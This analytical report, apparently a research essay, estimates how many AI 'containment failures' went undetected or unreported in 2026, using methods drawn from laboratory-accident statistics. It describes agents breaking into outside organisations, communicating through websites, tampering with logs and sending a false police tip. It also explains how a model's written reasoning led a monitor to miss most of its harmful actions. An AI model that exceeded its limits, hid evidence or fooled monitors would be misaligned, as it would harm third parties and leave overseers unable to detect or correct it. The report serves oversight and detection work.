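The companies' filings reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7 per cent. They covered the risk type for 67 per cent of system failures, such as security flaws and false output, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The researchers conclude that companies include harm to other people in their filings mainly when it becomes a financial risk for the company. However, the share of incidents whose risk type was missing from the filings fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026.

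Companies don't have to tell investors about incidents too small to matter to them, so it would be wrong to treat 1.7 per cent as a reporting share and derive a multiplier of 58 from it. All 1,901 incidents were also already public, since the databases rely on press coverage, so the study measures disclosure to investors, not concealment. Matching by type of risk is also lenient. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already led to an incident.

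The study's largest limitation for containment failures is that it leaves out private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which account for eight of the nine failures traced earlier. Its main finding may still apply to them, because an organisation that never noticed an AI agent in its systems can't sue or complain, so the escape costs the developer nothing until somebody reveals it. Rules based on investors' interests would therefore probably be least effective for the incidents most likely to go unreported.

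### Pressures on developers and testers

Developers have given some reasons themselves. OpenAI said its agents' behaviour fitted none of the usual incident categories, which is a problem of recognising incidents. Anthropic said it withheld names because of the affected organisations' wishes and security. OpenAI's delays over the German wiki and its two "critical" incidents are documented, but the reasons are not and, as at Texas A&M, can only be inferred.

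Legal liability is a plausible reason for not reporting. An organisation that is told a model broke into its systems may discover that it has grounds for a legal claim. Disclosure has already had unwelcome consequences, including the Australian investigation of OpenAI and the Philadelphia police's criticism of Anthropic. The idea that such consequences have kept other incidents secret is an inference from how institutions behave elsewhere.

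A developer preparing to sell shares has a reason to withhold bad news, which could lower the price. But Allmendinger and colleagues point out that describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened can mislead investors, and companies may be liable for misleading statements. They suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent. The same incident could matter much more to investors in a company whose whole business is AI models. Going public might therefore improve disclosure of serious escapes while doing little for minor ones.

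Competition could discourage developers from disclosing an escape, because a full account may reveal an unreleased model, a test method or a weakness in the developer's network. This argument, too, is based on incentives. Laboratories offer only a partial parallel. The GAO testimony suggests that research institutions keep quiet to avoid bad publicity and scrutiny from their funding agencies.

Testing firms have a similar funding problem because they may depend on the developer for both payment and access to models. A confidentiality agreement would also leave the decision to publish with the developer. Consistent with this, Anthropic and OpenAI, not the testing firms, published the incidents in tests that outside firms had built or run. But Anthropic found its incidents itself, so it was natural for it to announce them. The UK AI Security Institute, which does not depend on developers for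 funding, published its own incidents.

Developers' employees also have confidentiality obligations. Anthropic's agreement with METR permits staff to share confidential information, which would be unnecessary if they could already do so freely. Any claim that such restrictions have stopped someone from reporting an escape would also be an inference. Nurses without permanent contracts reported less, which suggests that job security matters, although an AI engineer may find another job more easily than a nurse on a temporary contract.

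### Incidents that developers chose to publish

Anthropic's disclosures are the best evidence that developers do not always hide what they can. The affected parties it reached had not known that an AI model was involved, so outsiders probably had little chance of tracing these incidents to Anthropic. By the inequality above, a company concerned only with avoiding penalties would not have disclosed them.

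One explanation is that reporting has benefits, which reduce R and can make it negative. Twenty of the 21 laboratories in the inspector general's survey named at least one benefit. Eleven mentioned better procedures, and five mentioned trust and transparency. One comment was that reporting lets the regulator hear about an incident before it reaches the news. An AI developer might similarly gain credit with customers and governments for finding its own failures. The timing probably also helped Anthropic, because OpenAI had disclosed a more serious incident nine days earlier, which would make a milder one look less alarming.

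A company that publishes some incidents may not publish all of them. OpenAI gave a detailed and unflattering account of the warnings it had missed before the Hugging Face breach, yet outside researchers helped reveal several of its other cases two months later. The share of incidents a company reports may also change over time, so figures from the summer of 2026, when the whole industry was under scrutiny, may be too high for earlier years.

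Companies that publish nothing are the hardest to interpret. American regulators have faced the same difficulty with laboratories. From 2013 to 2015, 201 of 275 registered institutions reported no theft, loss or release of a select agent, and the CDC was concerned that institutions with no reports for years might be underreporting and pose a greater risk. Some of them probably had nothing to report. The seven institutions in the survey that had never reported anything averaged three laboratories each, compared with nine for the others. All nine AI failures traced earlier come from two developers and one government institute. A developer missing from that list may run fewer agents, may not have searched its transcripts, or may have kept quiet, and the public record does not show which.

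## Correcting for incidents not yet discovered

None of the nine AI containment failures traced earlier happened after July 2026. A count made in December would show a drop even if failures were just as frequent in the autumn as in the spring, because people have had less time to find the autumn's incidents. Developers have also tightened their tests since July, so some of the drop may be real.

In this invented example, five incidents happen on the first day of every quarter. Staff find two of each quarter's incidents within three months, one more within six, another within nine and the last within a year. On the last day of the year, an analyst counts the known incidents.

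| Quarter | Time since the incidents | Known | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 9 months | 4 | 5 |
| Third | 6 months | 3 | 5 |
| Fourth | 3 months | 2 | 5 |

Known incidents fall by 60 per cent over a year in which nothing changed. Twelve months later, the analyst would count five incidents in each of these quarters and see the same false decline over the most recent year.

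### Slow discovery and slow disclosure

The discovery lag is the time between an incident and the moment the operator learns of it. The disclosure lag is the time the operator then takes to make it public. Either lag can keep an incident out of a public count, and in laboratories both have been very long.

In early April 1979, a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores through an exhaust vent after someone removed a clogged filter and nobody replaced it. Soviet reports eventually put the toll at 96 cases and 66 deaths. Senior officers learned of the accident at the time but didn't tell city officials. In June 1980 residents heard that contaminated meat was to blame. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, didn't admit the accident until 1992, which made the disclosure lag 13 years, although the discovery lag was probably only days.

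In late July and August 2019, an animal vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and its waste gas carried live *Brucella* to a nearby veterinary institute and the surrounding neighbourhoods. The first infections came to light about three months later, in November. By December, 181 people had tested positive. By 30 November 2020, the city's health commission had recorded 10,528 cases among 68,571 people tested. A count of incidents would have been correct by the end of 2019, but the number of victims would have been far too low for another year. Official data on the leak remain sparse, so slow disclosure may explain part of the delay in counting victims.

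Outsiders can't always tell an undiscovered incident from one that a laboratory knew about but didn't report. In spring 2004, the SARS virus escaped from a virology institute in Beijing and caused a small outbreak. Antibody tests in May showed that two students at the institute had caught the virus separately in February. Both had been in hospital in February, so the institute may have known about them long before the tests.

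Discovery lags may follow a pattern that an analyst can estimate, but a disclosure lag can depend on a political decision. Nobody could have predicted the disclosure lag for Sverdlovsk from the delays in other cases.

### Delays in Canada

Canada's surveillance system measures the time from an incident to the laboratory's report to the regulator, which includes both the delay in discovering the incident and the delay in reporting it. Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022*, found that laboratories reported 25 of the 40 confirmed exposure incidents within a week, with a median delay of 5.5 days. The median was six days in 2023 and, according to Tran and colleagues, five in 2024. Based on these figures, a count made a month or two after the end of the year should be nearly complete.

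*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports that a quarter of reporting delays exceeded 16.25 days, more than double the equivalent figure for the previous year. The increase came from an on-site inspection that uncovered unreported incidents from as far back as 2016. The median barely changed, because a few very late reports hardly affect it. Before the inspection, those incidents were missing from both the count and the delay figures, so reporting looked faster than it was.

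Later revisions to the Canadian totals have been small. The yearly average in Nafees and colleagues implies a total of 371 incidents for 2016 to 2022, ten more than Balbontin and colleagues had counted for the same years. Tran and colleagues raised the 2023 rate from 60 to 61.5 per 1,000 licences, or about two more incidents if the number of licences was unchanged. Some of these increases may be due to reclassification. Either way, delay seems to be a minor problem in Canada for incidents that laboratories eventually report.

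### The correction

Let F(t) be the share of incidents that someone discovers within time t. If n incidents from a given period are known, and they happened a time t ago, the estimated total is

N = n / F(t)

In the invented example, staff find 40 per cent of incidents within three months. Dividing the two known incidents from the latest quarter by 0.4 gives an estimate of five. The same calculation for the earlier quarters (3/0.6, 4/0.8 and 5/1) also gives five, so the corrected counts no longer show the false decline.

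The estimate of five is right only if every incident has had the full three months to be found. Incidents happen throughout a quarter, and people have had almost no time to find those from its last week. If incidents are spread evenly and F rises steadily from zero to 40 per cent over the three months, the average share found by the end of the quarter is 20 per cent, so two known incidents would imply a total of ten.

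Chance also makes the estimate uncertain when the numbers are this small. Even if F were exactly 40 per cent, two known incidents would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with any total from two to about 15. A quarter with no known incidents gives an estimate of zero, but if five had happened, there would be about an 8 per cent chance that none had been discovered yet.

F corrects only for late discovery, and in practice it describes incidents that someone eventually finds. Accounting for incidents that nobody will ever find also requires the detection share d. An analyst who uses both has to estimate d from incidents old enough that the late discoveries have already been made. Otherwise, the calculation will correct for late discovery twice.

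### Why the correction tends to be too small

The analyst has to estimate F from incidents that people have already found. This sample leaves out the incidents that take longest to discover, so the estimate is too high. At the end of the invented year, 14 incidents are known, and staff found eight of them within three months. That gives an F of 8/14, or 57 per cent, when the true figure is 40 per cent. Dividing the two known incidents from the last quarter by 57 per cent gives an estimate of 3.5 incidents for that quarter instead of five.

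Statisticians call such data right-truncated, which means an incident enters the data only if its lag is shorter than the time since it happened. This is worse than the usual problem in a medical trial because researchers there know how many patients are still alive when the trial ends, whereas an analyst of incidents doesn't know how many have yet to be discovered.

The standard correction starts with the longest lag between an incident and its discovery and works backwards to shorter ones. At each step, it compares only incidents that happened long enough ago for a lag of that length to have been observed.

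- Only the first quarter's incidents have had 12 months. Staff found five of them in that time, four of them within nine months, which gives 4/5.
- The first two quarters' incidents have had at least nine months. Staff found eight within nine months, six of them within six, which gives 6/8.
- The first three quarters' incidents have had at least six months. Staff found nine within six months, six of them within three, which gives 6/9.

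Multiplying the three fractions gives 0.4, the true value of F at three months, and the estimate for the last quarter returns to five.

The method can't account for incidents that take longer to discover than the longest delay in the data. Suppose each quarter also had five incidents that nobody finds for two years. None of them would be known at the end of the first year, so the calculation would still give 40 per cent and five incidents, when the true figures were 20 per cent and ten. The estimate of five therefore covers only incidents that will be discovered within a year.

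Laboratory history suggests that some incidents can take decades to be recognized. An H1N1 influenza virus that had been extinct in people for about 20 years reappeared in 1977, nearly identical to strains from around 1950. A laboratory origin became widely accepted only in 2009–2010. A decade of data on laboratory accidents would not have revealed such a long delay.

The remedy also assumes that lags follow the same pattern throughout the period. If staff start searching harder halfway through the year, the fractions mix two patterns, and their product doesn't match either one.

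### A delay model for AI incidents

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a correction of this kind to the AI Incident Database. They calculated the lag between each incident and its report, and discarded lags that were negative or longer than five years, typically 8 to 13 per cent of records. They then fitted a log-normal curve, in which most lags are short and a few are very long. It fitted better than two common alternatives. They also raised the counts for recent months to allow for reports still to come, a procedure called nowcasting.

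The correction has been tried on self-driving car incidents, where it covers the latest six months, and on deepfake incidents, where it covers the latest four. Deepfake incidents since 2021 had a median lag of one day, and 97.7 per cent reached the database within four months. The model multiplies the count for the most recent month by at most five, which amounts to assuming that F is never below 20 per cent.

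The model assumes that a lag doesn't depend on the incident's severity. That seems doubtful for containment failures, since a break-in at a company is more likely to attract attention than an AI model reading a web page it shouldn't have. It also assumes that the pattern of lags is constant over time, which Abraham and colleagues hope to relax in future work. Discarding lags of more than five years probably removes many wrongly entered dates, but it would also remove the Sverdlovsk incident.

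Truncation may also account for some of the fall in reporting lags for deepfakes. Lags of several years were common before 2019, and the median since 2021 has been a day. Reporting probably did get faster, but the data end in 2025, so they omit any 2024 incident that takes several years to be reported.

Assuming the fitted curve for self-driving cars has its parameters in days, like the other delay figures, the median lag is about 17 days, but only 82 per cent of reports arrive within six months. Nearly a fifth would therefore arrive after six months, when the correction no longer allows for them.

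Abraham and colleagues could check the results for cars, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The two series were barely correlated (0.12). Shifting one against the other by up to six months raised the correlation to 0.20 at most, which was not statistically significant. Delay was therefore not the main reason the database differed from the official record. Many of the missing collisions would presumably never be added, because the database relies on press coverage and most minor collisions don't get any.

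### What the AI lags can support

The AI containment failures from 2026 have discovery lags that run from less than a day to about seven months.

| Containment failure | Discovery lag | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: first route to the internet | About 0 days | About 3 months |
| UK AI Security Institute: hacking exercise | 3 days | 7 days |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 12 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 72 days | 11 days |
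| Anthropic: three failures found in July | Up to almost 4 months | 6 days |
| Anthropic: early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | About 7 months | Up to 39 days |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics | Unclear | Unclear (98 days in total) |

In most of these cases, discovery took longer than disclosure. Press accounts can confuse the two. OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and warned Hugging Face the same day, but Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI took ten days to tell the company. The Philadelphia police complained about a delay of more than two months. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), Anthropic told them on 7 October, nine days after finding the tip.

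The British hacking exercise and OpenAI's first route to the internet are the exceptions. An internal team at OpenAI noticed the route almost at once, but it became public only with the technical report that Axios covered on 26 August. Whether the discovery lag was zero depends on who counts as the operator. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand what was happening on 6 July, so counting until they understood, the lag was at least 41 days.

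Without the Medicare case, eight failures have a usable discovery lag. Four were found within three months. Three more, which Anthropic found on 24 July, are borderline because the earliest dated from April, and only those after 24 April would fall within three months. F at three months, the share found by then, could therefore range from 4/8 to 7/8, or 50 to 88 per cent. Three of the nine failures happened between July and September, so simply dividing by F would give a total of between 3.4 and six for that quarter. The record has no failures from October onwards, so the correction gives zero for that period.

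These figures are much less certain than they look. If the right share is four out of eight, the 95 per cent interval for F runs from about 22 to 78 per cent, giving multipliers from 1.3 to 4.6. That interval assumes the eight discoveries are independent, which they aren't.

Four of the eight lags ended when they did because Anthropic began searching after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. An incident from April might have had a lag of only weeks if OpenAI had made a similar announcement in May, or seven months if it had done so in November. Those four lags therefore reflect the date of the search more than how long an escape normally stays hidden. Working backwards from the longest lag doesn't correct for this, because that method assumes that an incident's chance of discovery depends on its age, and here it depended mostly on when the search began. The Canadian inspection had a similar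 effect on a much larger set of reports.

The way failures are discovered has also changed since July. If the live classifier Anthropic has installed works, the company will find new failures within minutes, and a correction based on the old lags would be too large for its autumn tests. A developer that has neither searched its transcripts nor installed such a monitor may have longer lags than any in the table, which would make the correction too small. A single F for the whole industry would average over these differences and would not describe any one company.

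The slow end of the curve is equally uncertain. Anthropic's hacking evaluations began in February 2025, so by December 2026 an escape from the first of them could have stayed hidden for about 22 months. The longest recorded lag is seven months. Earlier models may have been too weak to break into anything, and Anthropic found no more break-ins as serious as the four already known when it ran a large search. But OpenAI was still disclosing serious cases in October, some of them months old.

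Estimating F at three months to within ten percentage points would take roughly 100 independent discoveries. The record has only eight.

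## Estimating what a search has missed

Some incidents stay hidden however long people wait, and estimating their number requires evidence of how well the search works. An analyst can compare the search's findings with someone else's list of incidents, plant known incidents among the transcripts to see whether the search finds them, calculate how common incidents could still be when the search finds none, or read a sample of the transcripts the search didn't flag.

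### Comparing two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then fishing again. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. Capture–recapture applies the same reasoning to incidents, using the overlap between two or more incomplete lists.

Suppose a developer lists 12 containment failures, an outside researcher lists eight, and three are on both lists. The developer knew about three of the researcher's eight, so it probably knows about three eighths of all failures. If 12 is three eighths of the total, the total is 32. Writing n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the lists and m for the number of shared incidents gives

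N = n₁ × n₂ / m

This formula tends to overestimate when the lists are short, and it gives no answer when they share nothing. A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman reduces the bias and never divides by zero:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

In the example, it gives 13 × 9 / 4 − 1, or about 28. The two lists name 17 different incidents between them, so about 11 would be missing from both. This estimate is imprecise because only three incidents appear on both lists. Even if all the method's assumptions hold, the 95 per cent interval for the total runs from 18 to about 130.

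The analyst also has to recognise when two entries describe the same incident. Overlooking one of the three matches would raise the simple estimate from 32 to 48. Matching entries is a practical problem for AI incidents because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names in its October report.

More seriously, the method assumes the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. If the researcher found some cases by reading the developer's announcements, the lists would share too many incidents and the estimate would be too low. With six shared incidents instead of three, it would fall from 32 to 16. If journalists ignored incidents a company had already published, the lists would share too few and the estimate would be too high. With only one shared incident, it would be 96.

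Lists can be dependent even if their compilers never communicate, because serious incidents are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 20 serious incidents and 100 minor ones, and each list contains half of the serious incidents and a tenth of the minor ones. Each list then has 20 entries, and on average the two share five serious incidents and one minor one. The formula gives 20 × 20 / 6, or about 67, when the true total is 120. Applying the formula separately to serious and minor incidents would give the correct totals of 20 and 100.

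A third list helps to reveal dependence. Among the incidents on list C, the analyst can check whether those on list B are also more likely to be on list A. If they are, A and B are probably dependent, and the analyst can correct for it. One common model estimates the number of incidents on no list as

(ABC × A × B × C) / (AB × AC × BC)

where each term is the number of incidents on exactly those lists. Say two incidents are on all three lists, four are on A and B only, two are on A and C only, and two are on B and C only. Another eight are on A alone, six on B alone and four on C alone. The model estimates 2 × 8 × 6 × 4 / (4 × 2 × 2) = 24 missing incidents, which brings the 28 known ones to a total of 52. Using only lists A and B would have given about 37.

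The model still assumes that the dependence between A and B is as strong for incidents not on C as for incidents on C. Nobody can check this without knowing how many incidents are on none of the lists.

Researchers have used the method on occupational injuries and infections. In 2006 Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues matched the official injury survey for Michigan with workers' compensation claims and other records. The survey had missed 61 per cent of the injuries and illnesses they could identify, and capture–recapture raised the estimate to as much as 68 per cent. For Legionnaires' disease, van Hest and colleagues linked Dutch notifications, laboratory results and hospital admissions from 2000 and 2001. The three registers contained 780 patients, and doctors had notified 373 of them. The researchers estimated a total of 886 patients, with a 95 per cent interval from 827 to 1,022. That total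 implies a multiplier of about 2.4 for notifications. These estimates were fairly precise because the registers contained hundreds or thousands of cases and the researchers could match individual people.

Anthropic's July incidents have neither advantage. Its search found three incidents. The affected organisations might have supplied a second list, but Anthropic reported that the two it had reached had not detected the activity, so that list is empty and there is no overlap. The simple formula becomes 3 × 0 / 0, which is undefined. Chapman's version gives 4 × 1 / 1 − 1 = 3, as if the search had missed nothing, because it always returns the length of the first list when the second is empty. A fourth incident, discovered in August, showed that three was too low.

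The third organisation's answer could not have made the method work. Anthropic had notified all affected parties by September, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). If the third organisation had noticed its intruder, the second list would have one entry, which is also on the first list, and both formulas would still give an estimate of three. Anthropic contacted only organisations its own search had identified, so their answers could never add an incident to its list. A useful second list would have to come from people who noticed an intruder without hearing from Anthropic.

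The lists for OpenAI's agents are more promising. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that six sets of independent investigators found more than ten previously undisclosed websites that the agents had used to communicate. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, reports at least 12. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that the forensics company Asymmetric Security identified 55 websites from which agents had taken data between March and 20 September.

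These totals can't produce an estimate without the number of websites that appear on both lists. Two lists of 12 websites each would suggest a total of about 14 if they shared ten, and 72 if they shared two. Even with the full lists, an estimate could be unreliable. Asymmetric was looking for data collection and the other investigators for message boards, so many sites on one list may never have been eligible for the other. Asymmetric also started its investigation after press reports of earlier cases, which makes it doubtful that the searches were independent. The estimate would also count websites rather than containment failures, and one failure can involve many websites. Most of the data Asymmetric traced was public, so some of its 55 sites may not represent a failure.

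### Planting known cases

A search's sensitivity is the fraction of real incidents in the examined runs that it finds. To measure it, someone outside the search team can insert known incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. If it finds 45 of 50, the estimated sensitivity is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 78 to 97 per cent. If the search also found nine real incidents, the estimated total in the examined runs would be about ten.

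Small tests are much less informative. A search that finds all ten planted cases could still have a true sensitivity as low as 69 per cent.

Planted cases should go through every stage of the search, including human review. If an automated filter passes on 95 per cent of incidents, an AI reviewer flags 90 per cent of those and human staff accept 90 per cent of the flags, the overall sensitivity is about 77 per cent. The human stage matters because reviewers at Anthropic sometimes dismissed flawed training environments as false alarms after automated monitors had correctly flagged them. The same could easily happen when people review transcripts for escapes. The reviewers must not know which cases are planted, or they will take more care with them.

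The estimate is more reliable the more closely the planted incidents resemble real ones. An engineer faking an escape might write a transcript in which the model's output states outright that it has reached the real internet and will attack a company. A search could catch every transcript like this and still miss a real attack in which the model's reasoning had concluded that the company was fictional.

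Anthropic's tests of its monitors show how large this effect can be. When Anthropic ran one monitor over the transcripts of the three July incidents, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Claude Mythos 5's actions. It flagged about 50 per cent of the same actions when researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left its commands and their results. A planted case with less persuasive reasoning would therefore have made the monitor look far better than it was. The monitor would have caught the other two incidents, though it would probably have missed the one involving the research model if that model had not noticed and described the harm it caused.

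That makes two of three, or 67 per cent, with an interval from about 9 to 99 per cent. The percentage is nearly useless, but Anthropic learned what to fix from the reason for the miss.

Different tools also miss different cases. A classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions but only 7 per cent of the research model's, possibly because that run looked unusually like an ordinary hacking exercise. Testers therefore need to plant several kinds of case and measure sensitivity separately for each, because an overall average would depend mostly on how many of each kind they chose to plant.

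Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again, but with only four cases, that result alone is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 40 per cent. Anthropic already knew about the four when it broadened the search, so they were probably an easier test than unfamiliar incidents would be.

Recreating real incidents in simulation is a reasonable way to get more cases. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Their transcripts would be useful planted cases because they contain the kind of reasoning that misled the monitor. However, the models were right about the simulation this time, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

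Outside experts can supply harder cases. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new weaknesses, according to METR. Such work shows which incidents a monitor could miss, but it doesn't measure the monitor's sensitivity, because the attackers were deliberately looking for failures.

Planted cases cannot account for records that have disappeared. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models never tried to conceal evidence.

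### When a search finds nothing

Finding no incidents puts a limit on how common they can be. Suppose each run has a chance p of containing an incident, independently of the others. The chance that n runs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the incident rate is therefore about 3/n. A search that catches only a fraction s of incidents gives a weaker limit:

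p ≤ 3 / (n × s)

If a search of 10,000 runs has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and finds nothing, the true rate could still be as high as one in 3,000. With a sensitivity of 50 per cent, it could be as high as about one in 1,700. In either case, the true rate may be zero.

In August, METR (2026) announced that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It promised a more detailed update but didn't give the number of runs or the scan's sensitivity, so outsiders cannot calculate an upper bound on the rate. Even with perfect sensitivity, finding no cases in 1,000 runs would be consistent with a rate as high as one in 333, and finding none in 100,000 runs with a rate as high as about one in 33,000.

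Anthropic's July search found break-ins in about one in 23,500 runs. To show at the same level of confidence that its rate was lower, METR would have to scan roughly 70,500 runs and find no break-ins. That figure assumes perfect sensitivity; with 90 per cent sensitivity, METR would need about 78,000 runs. A smaller scan that found none would be consistent with METR having the same rate as Anthropic.

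The same applies to Anthropic's statement that models had not broken its sandbox in recent internal evaluations, because Anthropic did not say how many runs it checked.

The formula also treats every run as independent, which is rarely true of network settings. Anthropic's first hacking evaluations used a set of 40 challenges called Cybench. Suppose a tester runs each of 40 challenges 250 times and finds no escapes in the 10,000 runs. If all runs of a challenge share the same settings, the tester has checked only 40 cases for a connection that operators left open. The upper bound is then 3/40, or 7.5 per cent of challenges, rather than the 0.03 per cent obtained by counting runs. For containment failures that come from gaps in a test, the number of separate test environments is usually the better n.

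A bound also applies only to the kind of run that somebody searched. By Anthropic's count, Mythos 5 acted outside its permitted limits in about 21 per cent of its runs in the British hacking exercise, which allowed internet access. That rate is thousands of times higher than in the July search. Even at 21 per cent, a tester who tried only ten runs would have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing no violation.

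Finally, a report of "nothing found" usually means that nothing above some level of severity was found. In September, OpenAI said its review had so far not identified activity matching the Hugging Face case, according to Geo News' *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorised comms* (2026). Within days OpenAI disclosed six further incidents. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because a review can find many escapes without finding another as serious as Hugging Face. An upper bound based on a clean result should therefore apply only to incidents above the same level of severity.

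### Reading what the search set aside

Large searches usually start with a quick filter, and nobody looks closely at what it rejects. Researchers can estimate how much the filter missed by reading a random sample of the rejected material.

Anthropic's filter passed 9.2 million of roughly 481 million transcripts to a second stage, leaving about 472 million. Suppose someone read a random sample of 10,000 of those and found no incidents. By the formula above, up to 3 in 10,000 of the remaining transcripts could still contain one, and

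472 million × 3 / 10,000 ≈ 140,000

Even if readers found no incidents in the sample, the search could still have missed up to about 140,000 transcripts. That limit assumes the readers catch every incident, and it rises to about 177,000 if they catch only 80 per cent. Even perfect readers would need a sample of more than 14 million transcripts, with no incidents in it, to bring the limit below 100.

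Finding an incident in the sample would also leave the number of missed transcripts uncertain. One incident would give an estimate of about 47,000, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1,200 to 263,000.

The true number of misses is probably tiny compared with 140,000, because a model can hardly break into an outside company without leaving some of the signs of internet access that Anthropic's filter looked for. This is a good argument for trusting the filter, but it is based on how the filter works, and the random sample would add little to it. The argument might fail if an agent went through an intermediary inside the developer's network, as OpenAI's agents did with the package service, and the transcript showed only the intermediary's name.

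Reading effort would be better spent on the second stage. If a random sample of 10,000 transcripts that Claude cleared there contained no misses, the upper limit on misses at that stage would be about 2,800. That is about one-fiftieth of the limit for the rejected transcripts, because the pool is smaller. The second stage is also where persuasive reasoning could mislead an AI reviewer.

An analyst can narrow the pool further by sampling the riskiest groups more heavily. Suppose one million of the rejected transcripts came from hacking exercises without the usual safeguards. If a sample of 10,000 from that group contained no misses, the whole group would contain at most 300. The estimate for the other 471 million would then depend on the argument that they are much less dangerous. That seems reasonable for a model answering exam questions, but less so for agents doing ordinary research online,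 since OpenAI's agents got into trouble doing that.

### Runs that nobody searched

Search coverage is the fraction of relevant runs that a retrospective review examined. A search can miss an incident because it examined the transcript and failed to flag it, which is a failure of sensitivity, or because it never examined the transcript, which is a failure of coverage. If a search finds k incidents with coverage c and sensitivity s, the estimated total is

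N = k / (c × s)

Nine incidents found with 75 per cent coverage and 90 per cent sensitivity would imply a total of about 13.

The July search missed Anthropic's fourth incident because it never examined the transcript. As far as anyone knows, it caught every comparable incident in the 141,006 runs it did examine, since the much larger search afterwards found no others as severe. The July search could therefore have had excellent sensitivity and still missed one of the four incidents now on record because its coverage was incomplete.

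Adding planted cases to those 141,006 runs would not have exposed the problem. The search might have found all 50, giving Anthropic even more reason to trust a total of three. To test coverage as well, testers would have to plant the cases in the original archives before anyone chose which transcripts to examine.

The coverage correction also assumes that incidents are equally common in examined and unexamined runs, and it can mislead when they aren't. Anthropic has not said how many transcripts were in the overlooked set. If there were 1,400, coverage would have been 99 per cent, and dividing three incidents by 0.99 would give 3.03 when there were at least four. It would be better to calculate coverage separately for each kind of test, so that a large total doesn't hide poor coverage of a small group of risky runs.

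Measuring a search's coverage requires comparing it with a list of runs from another source, such as billing records or the logs of the computers that ran the models. The theft of a METR access key shows the value and limits of this comparison. In March 2026 an attacker began using the key, and over three weeks consumed credits worth about $600,000. METR traced the theft after its staff realised that a large increase in usage did not belong to any evaluation. They had not noticed sooner partly because they were used to heavy usage and odd error messages. A developer with millions of runs could have similar trouble spotting a group that nobody had listed.

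A search of the developer's archive can also miss what happens when outside testers run a model on their own systems, because the developer may not have the full transcripts.

Network logs could help with both coverage and sensitivity. Anthropic acknowledged that it and its testing partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. If one team searched the transcripts and another separately searched the network logs, the overlap between their lists of findings could be used for a capture–recapture estimate. The lists would not be fully independent, because a model that scans 9,000 targets stands out in both, so the estimate would probably be too low. The lists would still be a better basis for an estimate than asking only the victims the first search had identified.

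### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what data the analyst can get.

| Data available | Method | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more separately compiled lists with incidents that can be matched | Capture–recapture | The total, including incidents on no list |
| A searchable archive and realistic examples of incidents | Planted cases | Search sensitivity |
| A search with no findings, a known number of runs and a measured sensitivity | Zero-findings bound | The highest plausible incident rate |
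| Transcripts that a filter or reviewer cleared | Random sample, weighted towards risky groups | Incidents that the filter or reviewer missed |
| A separate record of all runs | Comparison with the runs searched | Search coverage |

A developer with access to its own archive should check coverage first, because the other checks apply only to runs that were included in the search. It should then use planted cases to estimate the search's sensitivity, which is needed to calculate the zero-findings bound. Random sampling is worthwhile mainly for small, risky groups of transcripts. Capture–recapture is useful only if the lists share at least a few incidents, and with three or more lists the analyst can also look for dependence among them.

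Outsiders can use fewer of these methods. Researchers who find traces of agents on public websites can compare their lists with one another without the developer's help, if they record enough detail to match the cases. Someone who has only the number of incidents a company announced can't use any of the methods. They would first need to know how many runs the company searched and how many planted cases it found.

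## Applying laboratory rates to AI, with a worked estimate

An analyst can use laboratory studies to estimate roughly what share of detected AI test failures are reported, but not what share are detected, and the total depends mostly on detection. Developers have acknowledged at least six cases in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems. Assuming developers report about 60% of the break-ins they notice, the true total is about 20 if they notice half of all break-ins and about 100 if they notice one in ten.

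### Where the comparison holds

Both fields rely on insiders. Manheim and Lewis observe that most known pathogen incidents came to light only in retrospect, often because somebody else revealed them. Hugging Face is the only victim of an AI break-in known to have noticed the intruder on its own. The news site The Next Web (TNW, 2026) quotes a researcher at the security company SentinelOne as saying that the models may have victims nobody knows about.

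Some incidents in both fields, such as the Dutch polio infection and the false police tip, also do no visible harm, so a count based on complaints would miss them.

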